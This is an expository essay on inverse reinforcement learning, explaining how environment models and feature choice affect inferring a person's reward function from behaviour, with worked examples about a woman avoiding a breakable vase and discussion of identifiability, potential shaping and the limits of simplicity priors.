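# Identifying human preferences from behaviour: the roles of environment models and feature choice

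## Inferring what someone wants from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of working out what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores situations by how desirable they are, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The inverse task starts with behaviour and tries to infer the reward function behind it.

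Economists have worked on the same task since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) lists people who face it, including labour economists who watch workers choose between job offers and engineers who record expert drivers. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) say the largest published application they know of is at Google Maps, where researchers inferred travellers' preferences about traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery from 110 million trips and used the result to recommend routes.

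To infer someone's preferences from their behaviour, an observer also needs a model of how the world responds to actions and a set of measurable properties in which to express those preferences.

### Alice's room

Suppose Alice crosses a room several times a day to reach a door, and in her way stands a vase that can break and that gathers dust if nobody wipes it. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) used a room with a breakable vase to study what a household robot could learn about its owner. They modelled the room as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form for a series of choices under uncertainty.

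A state is a full description of the room at one moment, including where Alice stands, whether the vase is whole and how dusty it is. An action is something she can do in that state, such as stepping forward or wiping the vase. The environment model, also called the "dynamics" or "transition function", gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. For Alice's room, it would reflect that a broken vase never mends itself and that dust settles whether or not anyone acts. The model is "Markov" if the next state depends only on the current state and action, so anything from the past that still matters must be included in the current state.

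The reward function gives each state a number for how much Alice wants it. Shah and colleagues build that number out of features, which are measured properties of a state. Their features for the room were the number of broken vases, standing on a carpet, and the location of each door. Every feature has a weight, and the reward is the weighted sum

r(s) = θ · f(s)

where f(s) is the list of feature values in state s and θ is the list of weights. A weight of −4 on broken vases means that each broken vase costs Alice four units of reward. If no feature records dust, no choice of weights can represent a wish for a clean vase.

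Alice's policy is the probability that she takes each action in each state. An observer who watches for long enough can learn her policy, at least for the states she visits. Her reward function is never observed, so it has to be inferred. The review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind* gives the standard statement of this problem: determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, its sensory inputs if needed, and a model of the environment "if available".

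An observer who only wanted to copy Alice would need only her policy, but that policy describes where she walks while the vase is in one particular place. If the vase is moved, much of the policy becomes useless, while her dislike of broken vases still applies. Economists want reward functions for the same reason. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have been so high for so long that past data contain little evidence of what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated car owners' preferences and calculated that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

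### The Boltzmann-rational model

To infer what someone wants from what they do, an observer must assume something about how wants produce actions. Perfect rationality is too strict an assumption, because a perfect maximiser takes the best action every time. If Alice squeezes past the vase on Monday and walks round it on Tuesday, from the same state, only a reward function that rates the two routes exactly equal can explain both days.

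The usual repair is to assume that Alice is Boltzmann-rational: she chooses better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. The value of an action has to include its later consequences, so the model needs a way of carrying future rewards back to the present. Shah and colleagues use these equations, for a fixed number of time steps:

Qₜ(s, a) = θ · f(s) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′), with the sum over next states s′

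Vₜ(s) = ln Σ exp(Qₜ(s, a)), with the sum over actions a

πₜ(a | s) = exp(Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s))

Q, the value of taking action a in state s at time t, is the reward of the state plus the average value of the next state, weighted by the environment model's probabilities T. V is the value of being in a state before choosing an action, and π is the resulting policy. The equations for Q and V are called the soft Bellman equations because V uses a logarithm of summed exponentials, which acts as a smoothed maximum, where Richard Bellman's original equation uses the plain maximum over actions. Many versions also multiply later rewards by a discount factor below 1, so that the distant future counts for less.

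Suppose Alice is standing in front of the vase and can either squeeze past, which breaks it half the time, or walk round, which makes her late. A broken vase has weight −4 and lateness has weight −1. She has no choices left once she reaches the door, so the value of each final state is its reward. Squeezing past is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × (−4) = −2, and walking round is worth −1. The values differ by 1, so walking round is e ≈ 2.72 times as probable as squeezing past, with probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27 respectively.

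If squeezing past always broke the vase, the gap would be 3 and she would walk round 95% of the time. If it broke the vase only one time in four, the gap would be 0 and she would take each route half the time. Her reward function is the same in all these cases.

How noisy Alice's choices are depends on the units of value. Rawat and Rust divide every value by a scale parameter σ before taking the exponential. With σ = 0.5, the gap of 1 gives a probability of 0.88 for walking round, and with σ = 2 it gives 0.62. As σ shrinks towards zero, Alice becomes a perfect maximiser, and as it grows, her choices become closer to random.

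The soft value of standing in front of the vase is ln(e⁻¹ + e⁻²) ≈ −0.69, which is higher than the value of either action because the model includes a bonus for unpredictability. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) describe the modelled person as maximising reward plus entropy, a measure of how unpredictable her choices are. Always walking round earns −1 and no bonus. Walking round with probability 0.73 and taking the other action with probability 0.27 earns −1.27 on average plus a bonus of 0.58, the highest total of any mixture. Rawat and Rust remark that it is not clear why people should care about the entropy of their own policy. For Gleave and Toyer, the bonus is useful because it lets the model treat poor choices as random mistakes.

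The smoothing also affects predictions over longer sequences. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with three equally good routes, two of which share a first stretch. A model that applies the exponential rule to ordinary, unsmoothed values gives the separate route a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each, because the traveller first chooses between the separate route and the shared stretch, which have equal values. With soft values, the shared stretch is worth ln 2 more because two equally good routes continue from it, so each of the three routes gets a probability of one third.

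### Likelihood and prior

The model predicts someone's behaviour from what they want. To use it to infer what they want, the observer computes how probable the observed behaviour would be under each candidate reward function. This probability is the candidate's likelihood.

Under one candidate description of Alice's preferences, she minds broken vases, with the weight of −4 used above, and under the other she is indifferent to them and only dislikes being late. She takes the detour with probability 0.73 if she minds broken vases, and with probability 0.27, by mistake, if she is indifferent. One detour therefore favours the first description by a factor of 2.72, and three detours on separate trips favour it by a factor of about 20.

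For a longer record, the observer multiplies together the probability of each action given its state and the probability of each state that followed. The state probabilities are the same whatever Alice wants, so they cancel when the observer compares what she might want. The environment model still affects the result, because every Q is calculated using it.

In practice, the observer starts with some weights and improves them step by step, rather than trying reward functions one at a time. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) showed that the direction of improvement is the difference between the feature totals in the observed behaviour and the totals the model predicts, so the totals agree at the best fit. If a simulated Alice breaks more vases than the real one, the weight on broken vases must go down further.

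A prior is the probability that the observer gives each candidate before seeing any behaviour. To update it, the observer multiplies each prior by the likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. An observer who starts with even odds on whether Alice cares about vases will be 95% sure that she does after three detours. An observer who starts at 10%, perhaps after meeting many people who don't care about vases, will be only 69% sure after the same detours.

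Shah and colleagues put a Gaussian prior on the weights, a bell curve that makes extreme weights improbable. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, keeps the whole distribution over reward functions instead of a single best guess. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that the method had worked only in fairly simple environments, because it is hard to scale. The prior matters however much data comes in, because only the prior can distinguish between reward functions that fit the data equally well. These include degenerate ones that fit perfectly but carry no useful information about Alice.

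### One model from two disciplines

The econometric version came first. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied how Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace engines. Rust's estimation method had an outer loop that searched over reward parameters and an inner loop that solved the Bellman equation for each trial value.

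In this tradition, the decision maker always chooses the best action, but partly for reasons the economist cannot see. Alice squeezes past the vase on days when she has some private reason to, such as carrying a heavy tray. Rust represented such reasons as random shocks to the value of each action and assumed that they follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The value of the best action, averaged over these shocks, then has an exact formula, the soft maximum, and the choice probabilities follow the exponential rule. Looking back on Rust's model, Rawat and Rust call the Gumbel assumption restrictive but say that it dramatically reduces the computation. The standard model also treats the shocks as independent over time, so carrying a tray on Monday does not make Alice more likely to carry one on Tuesday.

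Machine learning took up the problem in 2000, when Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, tried to recover a reward function from optimal behaviour. They found that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, and proposed choosing one that distinguishes the observed policy from its alternatives as clearly as possible. Ziebart and colleagues objected in 2008 that when behaviour is imperfect, there is often no reward function that makes it both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. They used the principle of maximum entropy instead. Of all the distributions over routes that reproduce the observed feature totals, they chose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no further assumptions. Under this distribution, a route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward.

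They tested this on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The environment model was a map of over 300,000 road segments, and the 22 features included miles of each road type and the number of turns of each kind. On trips held back for testing, the predicted routes shared 79% of their distance with the drivers' own. Always predicting the fastest route gave 72%, so travel time alone accounts for much of how taxi drivers choose routes.

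Unlike following a route on a road map, squeezing past Alice's vase has an uncertain outcome. Entropy over whole sequences of events includes the randomness of the world as well as the randomness of her choices, and Gleave and Toyer point out that maximising it creates a bias towards actions with uncertain outcomes. In the example above, the even chance of a breakage would add a bonus of 0.69 for squeezing past and raise its predicted frequency from 27% to 42%. The 2010 paper by Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey removed the bias by counting only the unpredictability of each action given what the person knows at the time, which led to the soft Bellman equations.

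Rawat and Rust trace how the two fields reached this point independently, and Kang gives a short proof that the models coincide. If the shocks have a standard size and the entropy bonus has a matching weight, the same reward function yields the same values, policy and distribution of observable behaviour in both models. No record of states and actions, however long, could therefore show which account is right. But the accounts differ on what Alice wants. She squeezes past the vase on 27% of trips. If she had private reasons, she preferred that route on the day, but if those trips were mistakes, a helpful observer should disregard them.

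Rust had to specify how engines wear, and Ziebart and colleagues had a map and a list of road features before they looked at any trips. In 2019, Rohin Shah wrote that his own method depends crucially on the same two things, known dynamics and good features. He argued that dynamics are an empirical fact about the world that a powerful AI system should come to understand well, but he was not sure whether features are more like facts or more like values.

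## Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour

An observer with neither a model of the environment nor a set of features can still find reward functions that fit everything Alice does. However, far too many functions fit, and some are degenerate, meaning they fit perfectly but provide no useful information about what she wants. One way to recognise a degenerate reward function is to check whether the same method of constructing it would have produced a perfect fit if Alice had behaved differently. For example, "Alice likes doing whatever she does" would fit any behaviour, so an observer learns nothing about her preferences from it.

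Other kinds of ambiguity are harmless. If the observer adds 5 to the reward of every final state in Alice's walk, squeezing past the vase is worth 3 instead of −2, and walking round is worth 4 instead of −1. The gap is still 1, so she still walks round on 73% of trips. Over longer sequences, adding a constant to the reward for every step leaves behaviour unchanged only if the number of steps is fixed. If the walk ends at the door, a bonus for every step gives Alice a reason to take more steps. Doubling every reward doubles the gap, but the probabilities stay the same if the observer also doubles the noise scale σ, and the ranking of her options never changes.

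Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat ambiguity about the reward function as harmless for a given application if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in that application. A robot that only has to find the best policy can use any reward function that has the same best policies as the true one. If it has to choose between imperfect policies, it needs a reward function that ranks all policies correctly.

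### The zero reward

Ng and Russell noticed in 2000 that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, because all policies earn the same total. An observer who assumes only that Alice acts optimally therefore cannot rule out that she wants nothing. Skalse and Abate call a reward function trivial if it gives every policy the same value, and many functions besides the zero function do this.

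The Boltzmann-rational model deals with this case because it predicts that Alice would squeeze past and walk round equally often if she cared about neither vases nor lateness. Suppose she walks round on 73 trips out of 100. That record is about 59,000 times as probable with weights of −4 for a broken vase and −1 for lateness as it is with the zero reward. But this model of noisy choice also allows a different degenerate reward.

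### The log-policy reward

Suppose the observer gives rewards to actions as well as states, and sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability with which Alice takes it:

r(s, a) = ln π(a | s)

Suppose that when the vase is dusty, Alice leaves it alone with probability 0.8 and wipes it with probability 0.2. The observer then assigns a reward of ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 to leaving it and ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61 to wiping it, and sets the rewards in every other state the same way.

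At the last time step there is no future to consider, so the value of each action is just its reward. The soft value of the state is

V = ln(e^−0.22 + e^−1.61) = ln(0.8 + 0.2) = ln 1 = 0

Every other state also has a soft value of 0, because the probabilities of its actions add up to 1. One step earlier, the value of an action is its reward plus the average value of the next state. That average is 0 whatever probabilities the environment model contains, because every next state has value 0. The value of each action is therefore just its reward, so the soft value of each state is again 0, and the same argument applies at every step back to the first. The predicted probability of leaving the vase alone is exp(−0.22 − 0) = 0.8, as observed.

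The fit no longer depends on the environment model. It would be equally good whether dust settled every night or never. The discount factor has no effect either, because it only multiplies zeros.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves this for continuous as well as finite sets of states and actions. It also shows that, for any amount of data, searching for the best log-policy reward function is equivalent to fitting a policy directly to the record, so the reward function the observer finds only restates the policy fitted to Alice's behaviour. With other families of reward functions, the two procedures can disagree on a finite record, because the value of the state that happened to follow an action can differ from the average value of the states that might have followed. With log-policy rewards, both values are 0, so the procedures agree.

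Rawat and Rust call this the "trivial estimator" and write out how it relates to the person's actual reward r. With σ = 1 and discount factor γ,

ln π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − V(s), with the sum over next states s′

When Alice stands in front of the vase, the log-policy reward for squeezing past is ln 0.27 ≈ −1.31. This is her expected return from squeezing past, −2, minus the value of her position before she chose, −0.69. This one number combines her dislike of broken vases, the chance of a breakage and the alternative of being late. Because the observer has attached it to the movement, it would still be −1.31 if somebody took the vase away.

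### The single-state reward

Sometimes an observer sees only the state in which a person left the world, not the person's policy. Skalse and Abate prove that anything calculated from a policy leaves the reward function at least as ambiguous as the policy does. In a known environment, the probabilities of the possible final states can be calculated from the policy, so the result applies to them.

The degenerate reward for this kind of data pays an amount w in the observed state, s*, and nothing in any other state. Suppose Alice has ten possible last actions before the observer arrives, each of which leads for certain to a different arrangement of the room. One of these arrangements is s*. A Boltzmann-rational Alice chooses it with probability

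e^w / (e^w + 9)

which is 10% for w = 0, 94% for w = 5 and 99.96% for w = 10.

The same thing happens over many steps. If actions have deterministic outcomes, the probability of a whole sequence is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, which here is w times the number of steps spent in s*. As w grows, nearly all the probability goes to the sequences that spend the most steps in s*. If Alice can reach s* and stay in it, these are the sequences in which she gets there as soon as possible and never leaves. The observer is then almost certain to find the room in s*.

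The reward fails to achieve this if Alice cannot reliably reach the state. If her only way there is a gamble that she can take only once and that succeeds half the time, no value of w can raise the probability above one half. The reward also fails if she cannot keep the world in that state. Suppose s* includes a candle that has burnt exactly halfway down, which is true for only one time step. Alice collects w once if the candle passes the halfway mark at any time before the observer arrives, so a larger w gives her more reason to light the candle but no reason to time it for the visit.

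In *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) considered training a neural network to produce a reward function from a single observed state. They expected the network to learn a function that merely identifies that state, because one state contains too little information to show which features matter. So they kept the reward as a weighted sum of features and learned the features separately. They also warn of a degenerate explanation in which the world started in the observed state and the person did nothing. Knowing which starting states are likely can rule this out, although the problem did not arise in their experiments.

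The single-state reward would be of little use to a household robot, because a cushion two inches out of place and a smashed vase would both score 0.

### Potential shaping

The reward functions so far are useless as descriptions of what Alice wants. Potential shaping starts from her actual reward function and produces others that fit her behaviour equally well. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a as follows:

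R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Andrew Ng and others introduced this transformation in 1999 and proved that it never changes which policies are optimal. To see why, add up the extra terms along a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each step:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, and that depends on where the person starts, not on anything she does. (If the sequence ends, the final state must have potential 0.)

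Shaping also leaves Boltzmann-rational behaviour unchanged. Kang proves this by showing that shaping shifts the value of every action in a state, and the soft value of the state, by the same amount, so the shifts cancel in the action probability exp(Q − V).

Suppose Alice's day ends one step after she reaches the door, and there is no discounting. Suppose also that the state with a broken vase has a potential of 4 and every other state has a potential of 0. The reward for breaking the vase then changes from −4 to −4 + 4 = 0, and the reward for moving from the broken vase to the end of the day changes from 0 to 0 − 4 = −4. Under the new reward function, Alice doesn't mind breaking the vase, but she dislikes ending the day after breaking it. Breaking the vase still totals −4 and squeezing past it still totals −2, so her behaviour can't show which reward function is hers.

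With rewards for complete moves, from one state to a particular next state, the potentials cancel in any environment. Economists usually attach rewards to a state and an action only. The observer must then replace the potential of the next state with its average:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

That average uses the transition probabilities of one environment, so, as Rawat and Rust point out, the shaped and original rewards can predict different behaviour once those probabilities change. One such shaped reward is the log-policy reward, which is the person's actual reward function shaped with the soft value V as the potential.

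Skalse and Abate note that when rewards are assigned to complete moves, an observer can redistribute reward among the possible outcomes of an action without affecting behaviour, as long as the average stays the same. Squeezing past breaks the vase half the time, and Alice's actual rewards are 0 if the vase survives and −4 if it breaks. Rewards of −2 for both outcomes would fit her behaviour equally well, and so would −4 if the vase survives and 0 if it breaks, which would mean that she wants the vase broken.

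### Counting the unknowns

Counting unknowns shows how much freedom a policy leaves in the reward function. With |S| states and |A| actions available in each, a policy supplies |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1. An unrestricted reward function over states and actions has |S||A| unknowns. The difference is |S|, which matches the freedom to choose a potential, since a potential assigns one number to each state.

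In a room with 1,000 states and 4 actions, the observer has to work out 4,000 unknown rewards from 3,000 numbers. If rewards can also depend on the next state, there are 4 million unknowns. Watching for longer makes the 3,000 numbers more accurate but does not provide more of them.

A policy does reveal how the actions in a state compare with each other. With σ = 1, Rawat and Rust give the relation as

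Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = ln(π(a | s) / π(a′ | s))

For Alice's two routes, this is ln(0.73/0.27) = 1. Anything that adds equally to the value of both routes has no effect on her behaviour.

Econometricians often make up the shortfall by assuming that they already know the reward for one "anchor" action in each state. In the bus-engine study, Kang explains, the anchor is replacing the engine, at a cost that the model takes as given. If the anchor action a° has a reward of 0, the soft Bellman equation for that action becomes

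V(s) = γ Σ T(s′ | s, a°) V(s′) − ln π(a° | s)

This equation contains no unknown rewards, so the observer can solve it for V using the policy and the environment model. The value of every other action is then V(s) + ln π(a | s), and the observer finds the action's reward by subtracting the discounted average value of the next state from this. If the observer chooses walking round as the anchor action, squeezing past gets a reward of −1. These rewards fit Alice's behaviour perfectly but don't include her dislike of being late.

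Kang calls the anchor a normalisation because it does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust say the assumption is "far from innocuous", since a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards and may give wrong predictions when the environment changes. The two views are compatible because any anchor fits behaviour in the original environment perfectly, so that behaviour cannot show that an anchor is wrong.

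Features reduce the number of unknowns instead. If Alice cares only about broken vases and lateness, her reward function has two weights, b and l, however many states the room has. Even so, her choice in front of the vase supplies only one equation:

l − b/2 = 1

The equation holds for b = −4 and l = −1, for b = −2 and l = 0, and for b = 2 and l = 2. The last pair describes someone who enjoys both breaking vases and being late. A second vase in the room, with a different chance of breaking, could supply the other equation.

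### What the usual models leave open

In a given environment, two reward functions over states and actions produce the same soft Bellman policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping. The count does not prove this, but according to Kang, the economists Magnac and Thesmar proved it in 2002 for dynamic discrete choice, and Cao and others proved the equivalent result for maximum entropy models in 2021.

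Skalse and Abate extended the analysis to rewards for complete moves and to other models of behaviour. They distinguished the soft Bellman model from the version that uses ordinary, unsmoothed values, and called only the latter "Boltzmann-rational". Under both models, the policy determines the reward function up to potential shaping and the redistribution of reward among outcomes.

Neither change affects how a reward function ranks policies in the original environment. So if Alice chooses the way the model assumes, every reward function that fits her policy ranks all policies there exactly as her own reward function does. Under the soft Bellman model, this is true even of the log-policy reward. A robot could use it to plan on Alice's behalf, as long as nothing in the room changed.

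An observer learns less from someone who never makes mistakes. If Alice always walks round, and lateness has a weight of −1, any weight below −2 for a broken vase explains her choice. Suppose she could also turn back and miss her appointment, which is worth −10. Squeezing past is better than turning back if a broken vase has a weight of −4, since it is then worth −2, but worse if the weight is −4,000, since it is then worth −2,000. If Alice never makes mistakes, she does neither, so the observer cannot tell which she would prefer if the detour were blocked. If she sometimes makes mistakes, she occasionally does each, and how often she does each one shows how bad she thinks it is.

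Skalse and Abate find that when behaviour is optimal, the compatible reward functions share the same best policies but generally rank the others differently. The observer can assign any value to each state, provided the rewards make the same actions achieve those values and all other actions fall short of them. Even this result requires the person to show all her best actions. If she might break ties by always taking the same route, then always walking round also fits someone who doesn't care which way she goes, and the observer can't be sure which policies are best.

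How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how one measures the distance between reward functions. Comparing their numerical values directly can be misleading. If broken vases are the only feature that matters, weights of −0.01 and 0.01 on that feature are close but rank policies in opposite orders, while −4 and −400 are far apart but give the same ranking. Skalse and Abate therefore constructed distances that are small exactly when acting on one reward function instead of the other can cause only a small loss of reward. These distances are zero between any two reward functions that fit a noisy chooser's policy.

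This is reassuring only if the observer knows how Alice turns what she wants into what she does.

### When the way of choosing is unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who has a correct environment model and knows the person's whole policy π, so no future action could surprise them. The observer still has to split the policy into a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p(R) = π.

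For every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that makes the two compatible, namely the planner that returns that policy whatever reward function it receives. For example, Alice may want the vase broken and still walk round it every day, if her choices don't depend on what she wants.

If an observer knows that a person acts optimally, watching her in enough different environments can narrow down the reward function. If the observer doesn't know how she plans, watching her in more environments may not help, because different reward functions can each be paired with a planner that accounts for whatever she does in each environment. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

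An assistant that cannot identify a person's reward function could perform badly. A policy's regret is the difference between the reward it receives and the reward the best policy would have received. Building on a theorem by Everitt and others, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever an assistant does, its regret under at least one possible reward function is at least half the worst regret that any policy could have under any reward function. The observer cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with the observed behaviour.

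The paper's main contribution is to show that preferring simple explanations does not solve this problem, though it normally overcomes results of this kind. The paper measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. If simplicity helped, the shortest joint description of a planner and reward function would identify what the person really wants.

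Suppose Alice always walks round a vase. One very short explanation combines a reward of 0 for every action with a planner that always returns her actual policy, so she wants nothing and acts from fixed routine. Another gives her a reward of 1 for each action she takes and 0 for any other, with a greedy planner that picks the highest immediate reward, so she wants to make exactly the movements she makes. A third reverses both parts, giving her −1 for each action she takes and 0 for any other, with a planner that picks the lowest immediate reward.

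Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no compatible pair can be much simpler than the three degenerate ones. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair produces the policy, and this takes only a little extra code, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. The degenerate pairs are only a little longer than the policy, because a few short instructions are enough to build each of them from it. This argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone who already knew the correct explanation of Alice could design a language that expresses it in a single character.

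A similar argument applies to sensible explanations. Reversing both the correct planner and the correct reward function gives an explanation in which Alice wants the opposite of what she really wants and is systematically bad at getting it. This explanation predicts exactly the same behaviour, and it is about as simple as the correct one because the reversal takes only a few instructions.

The paper also conjectures that a sensible explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A full account of a person's biases would need a great deal of numerical detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A complete planner would have to include the size of that effect and account for why it seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about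 what counts as irrational, across cultures and within them, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. Anyone who splits a policy into wants and mistakes has to take a position on such questions, which the policy does not settle. The conjecture is plausible, but the problem does not depend on it, because even if the correct explanation were the simplest, its reversal would be almost as simple.

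Armstrong and Mindermann think the usual assumption of noisy rationality is too strong, because people make systematic mistakes, and that simplicity is too weak. They hope that some modest assumptions between the two, combined with data, will still be enough to identify preferences. People already seem to do something like this when they judge what others want and where others go wrong. Their judgements often agree, although the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. The paper calls these normative assumptions.

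Even a weak assumption about rationality rules out many explanations of Alice's behaviour. Suppose the observer assumes only that Alice gets more of what she wants than she would by choosing at random. This excludes the zero reward, under which all policies do equally well. It also excludes the explanation in which she always picks the worst action, and the reversal of any explanation in which she does reasonably well.

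Turning such assumptions into a working method has proved difficult. In 2019 Rohin Shah and others tried to learn a planner from data, starting from noisy rationality and adjusting it to fit a systematically irrational agent. Armstrong and Mindermann called this a promising first try, but Skalse and Abate report that Shah and the others found significant practical challenges. Assuming too much rationality can also lead to wrong conclusions. If Alice keeps breaking vases because she forgets they are there, an observer who treats every mistake as random noise will become increasingly confident that she doesn't mind breaking them.

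The greedy explanation is consistent with even the strongest assumption about rationality, because under this explanation Alice is perfectly rational and gets everything she wants. To exclude it, the observer has to limit what she can want, for example by allowing preferences about outcomes, such as intact vases and arriving on time, but not about the movements of her own feet.

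## What a model of the environment adds

If Alice wants outcomes rather than movements, an observer who sees only her movements needs an environment model to work out which outcomes they lead to. With that model, the observer can also work out what Alice gave up by acting as she did, which changes in the room she caused, and how she would act if the room were different.

### The alternatives she gave up

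Alice's detour round the vase is only evidence that she cares about it if she could have squeezed past. If a sofa fills the gap, she would take the detour under any reward function, so the observer learns nothing from it. If the gap is open, the strength of the preference the observer should infer depends on how likely squeezing past is to break the vase. Alice walks round on 73% of trips, so the detour is worth 1 more to her than squeezing past. If lateness has a weight of −1, a broken vase must have a weight of −2 if squeezing past always breaks it, −4 if it breaks it half the time, and −8 if it breaks it one time in four. The observer therefore needs to know this probability, even though Alice usually avoids squeezing past.

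For drivers, a road map comes close to an exact model of this kind. It shows where each turn leads, so an observer can list the routes a driver did not take and compare their length, hills and scenery. If a driver takes a long way round when the map shows a shorter, steeper road, that is evidence that the driver dislikes hills. In the Google Maps study, Barnes and others (2024) fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters, and Rawat and Rust report that it improved route quality by 16–24% worldwide. Traffic and road closures make the map imperfect, but the researchers already knew where the roads led. Their success is therefore weaker evidence about settings where an observer must learn the dynamics as well as the preferences.

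*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes a maze in which an agent takes the shortest path to square x from wherever it starts. The agent may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, but less. The experimenter then moves the walls so that x is 11 steps away and y is 4, and the agent goes to y. With a discount factor of 0.8, and if the agent stays where it arrives, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21 times as much as x. The exponent is the number of extra steps needed to reach x, which the observer can count only by knowing the maze.

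### Changes she did not cause

Dust settles on the vase whether or not Alice acts, so a dusty vase doesn't by itself show that she likes it dusty, or even that she doesn't mind. To infer her preferences, a visitor has to compare what happened with what would have happened if she had acted differently. On an ordinary day, wiping would have kept the vase clean until the next evening, so leaving it suggests that the effort matters more to her than the dust. If builders next door are covering everything in dust by noon, the vase will be dusty either way, and leaving it shows only that she doesn't like wasted effort.

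Some features of the world are outside a person's control. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its present value, not on the person's actions or the rest of the state. Street noise outside Alice's room is an example. She can expect the same future noise whatever she does, so her dislike of it lowers the value of every action equally and doesn't affect her choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that if such a variable exists, no number of environments is enough to identify the reward function, even if the variable behaves differently in each.

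A robot might be able to close shutters that are too high for Alice to reach. Whether it should depends on how much she minds the noise, and nothing she has done in the room is evidence of that. The observer can at least tell from the environment model that finding out requires another method, such as asking her.

### From policy to rewards

The anchor method, which assumes the reward for one action in each state is known, shows where the inference uses the environment model. Kang describes the method in three steps.

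Each evening, Alice's vase is either dusty or clean. She leaves a dusty vase alone with probability 0.8 and wipes it with probability 0.2. She leaves a clean vase alone. A wiped vase is clean the next evening and dusty again the evening after. The discount factor is 0.9 per day.

The first step uses only the policy, which gives a difference in value of ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 between leaving the dusty vase and wiping it. The number doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the effort of wiping and how much from what happens afterwards.

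The second step finds the value of each state. The anchor action is leaving the vase alone, and the observer has learned from some other source that its reward is −1 on a dusty evening and 0 on a clean one. The environment model adds that leaving a dusty vase leads to another dusty evening, so

V(dusty) = −1 + 0.9 V(dusty) − ln 0.8

and V(dusty) ≈ −7.77. A clean evening always leads to a dusty one, so V(clean) = 0.9 × (−7.77) ≈ −6.99.

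The third step is to find the remaining reward. Wiping a dusty vase has a value of −7.77 + ln 0.2 ≈ −9.38. According to the environment model, wiping leads to a clean evening, which contributes 0.9 × (−6.99) ≈ −6.29. The other −3.09 is the immediate reward. If the dust accounts for −1 of it, as it does when she leaves the vase alone, the effort accounts for about −2.09.

The calculation therefore uses the transition function twice, first for the anchor action and then for every other action. It uses the anchor once, but all the other rewards depend on it. Suppose a second observer assumes that Alice doesn't mind dust, and so sets the reward for leaving the vase alone to 0 every evening. This observer gets a reward of −1.19 for wiping. The first and second observers' reward functions both reproduce her behaviour exactly. But if somebody puts a glass cover over the vase, so that it stays clean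 permanently once wiped, the first reward function predicts that she will wipe a dusty vase on 53% of evenings, and the second predicts 10%.

Anchors are easier to defend when people can quit the activity being studied. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study in which Lee and others looked at readers of serialised fiction, who can stop after any episode. The study sets the reward for stopping, and the value of everything that follows, to zero. This assumption is more plausible than a guess about how much Alice minds dust, but it still treats all readers as having equally good things to do instead.

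### Carrying a reward to a new environment

A smaller example shows how two reward functions can agree in one environment and disagree in the next. Action a leads to X, which is worth 1, and action b leads to Y, which is worth 0. The actions themselves are worth nothing. Potential shaping can add 5 to the reward for choosing a and subtract 5 from the reward at X, leaving both totals unchanged. If the environment then changes so that a leads to Y and b leads to X, the original rewards favour b, by 1 to 0, but the shaped rewards favour a, by 5 to −4.

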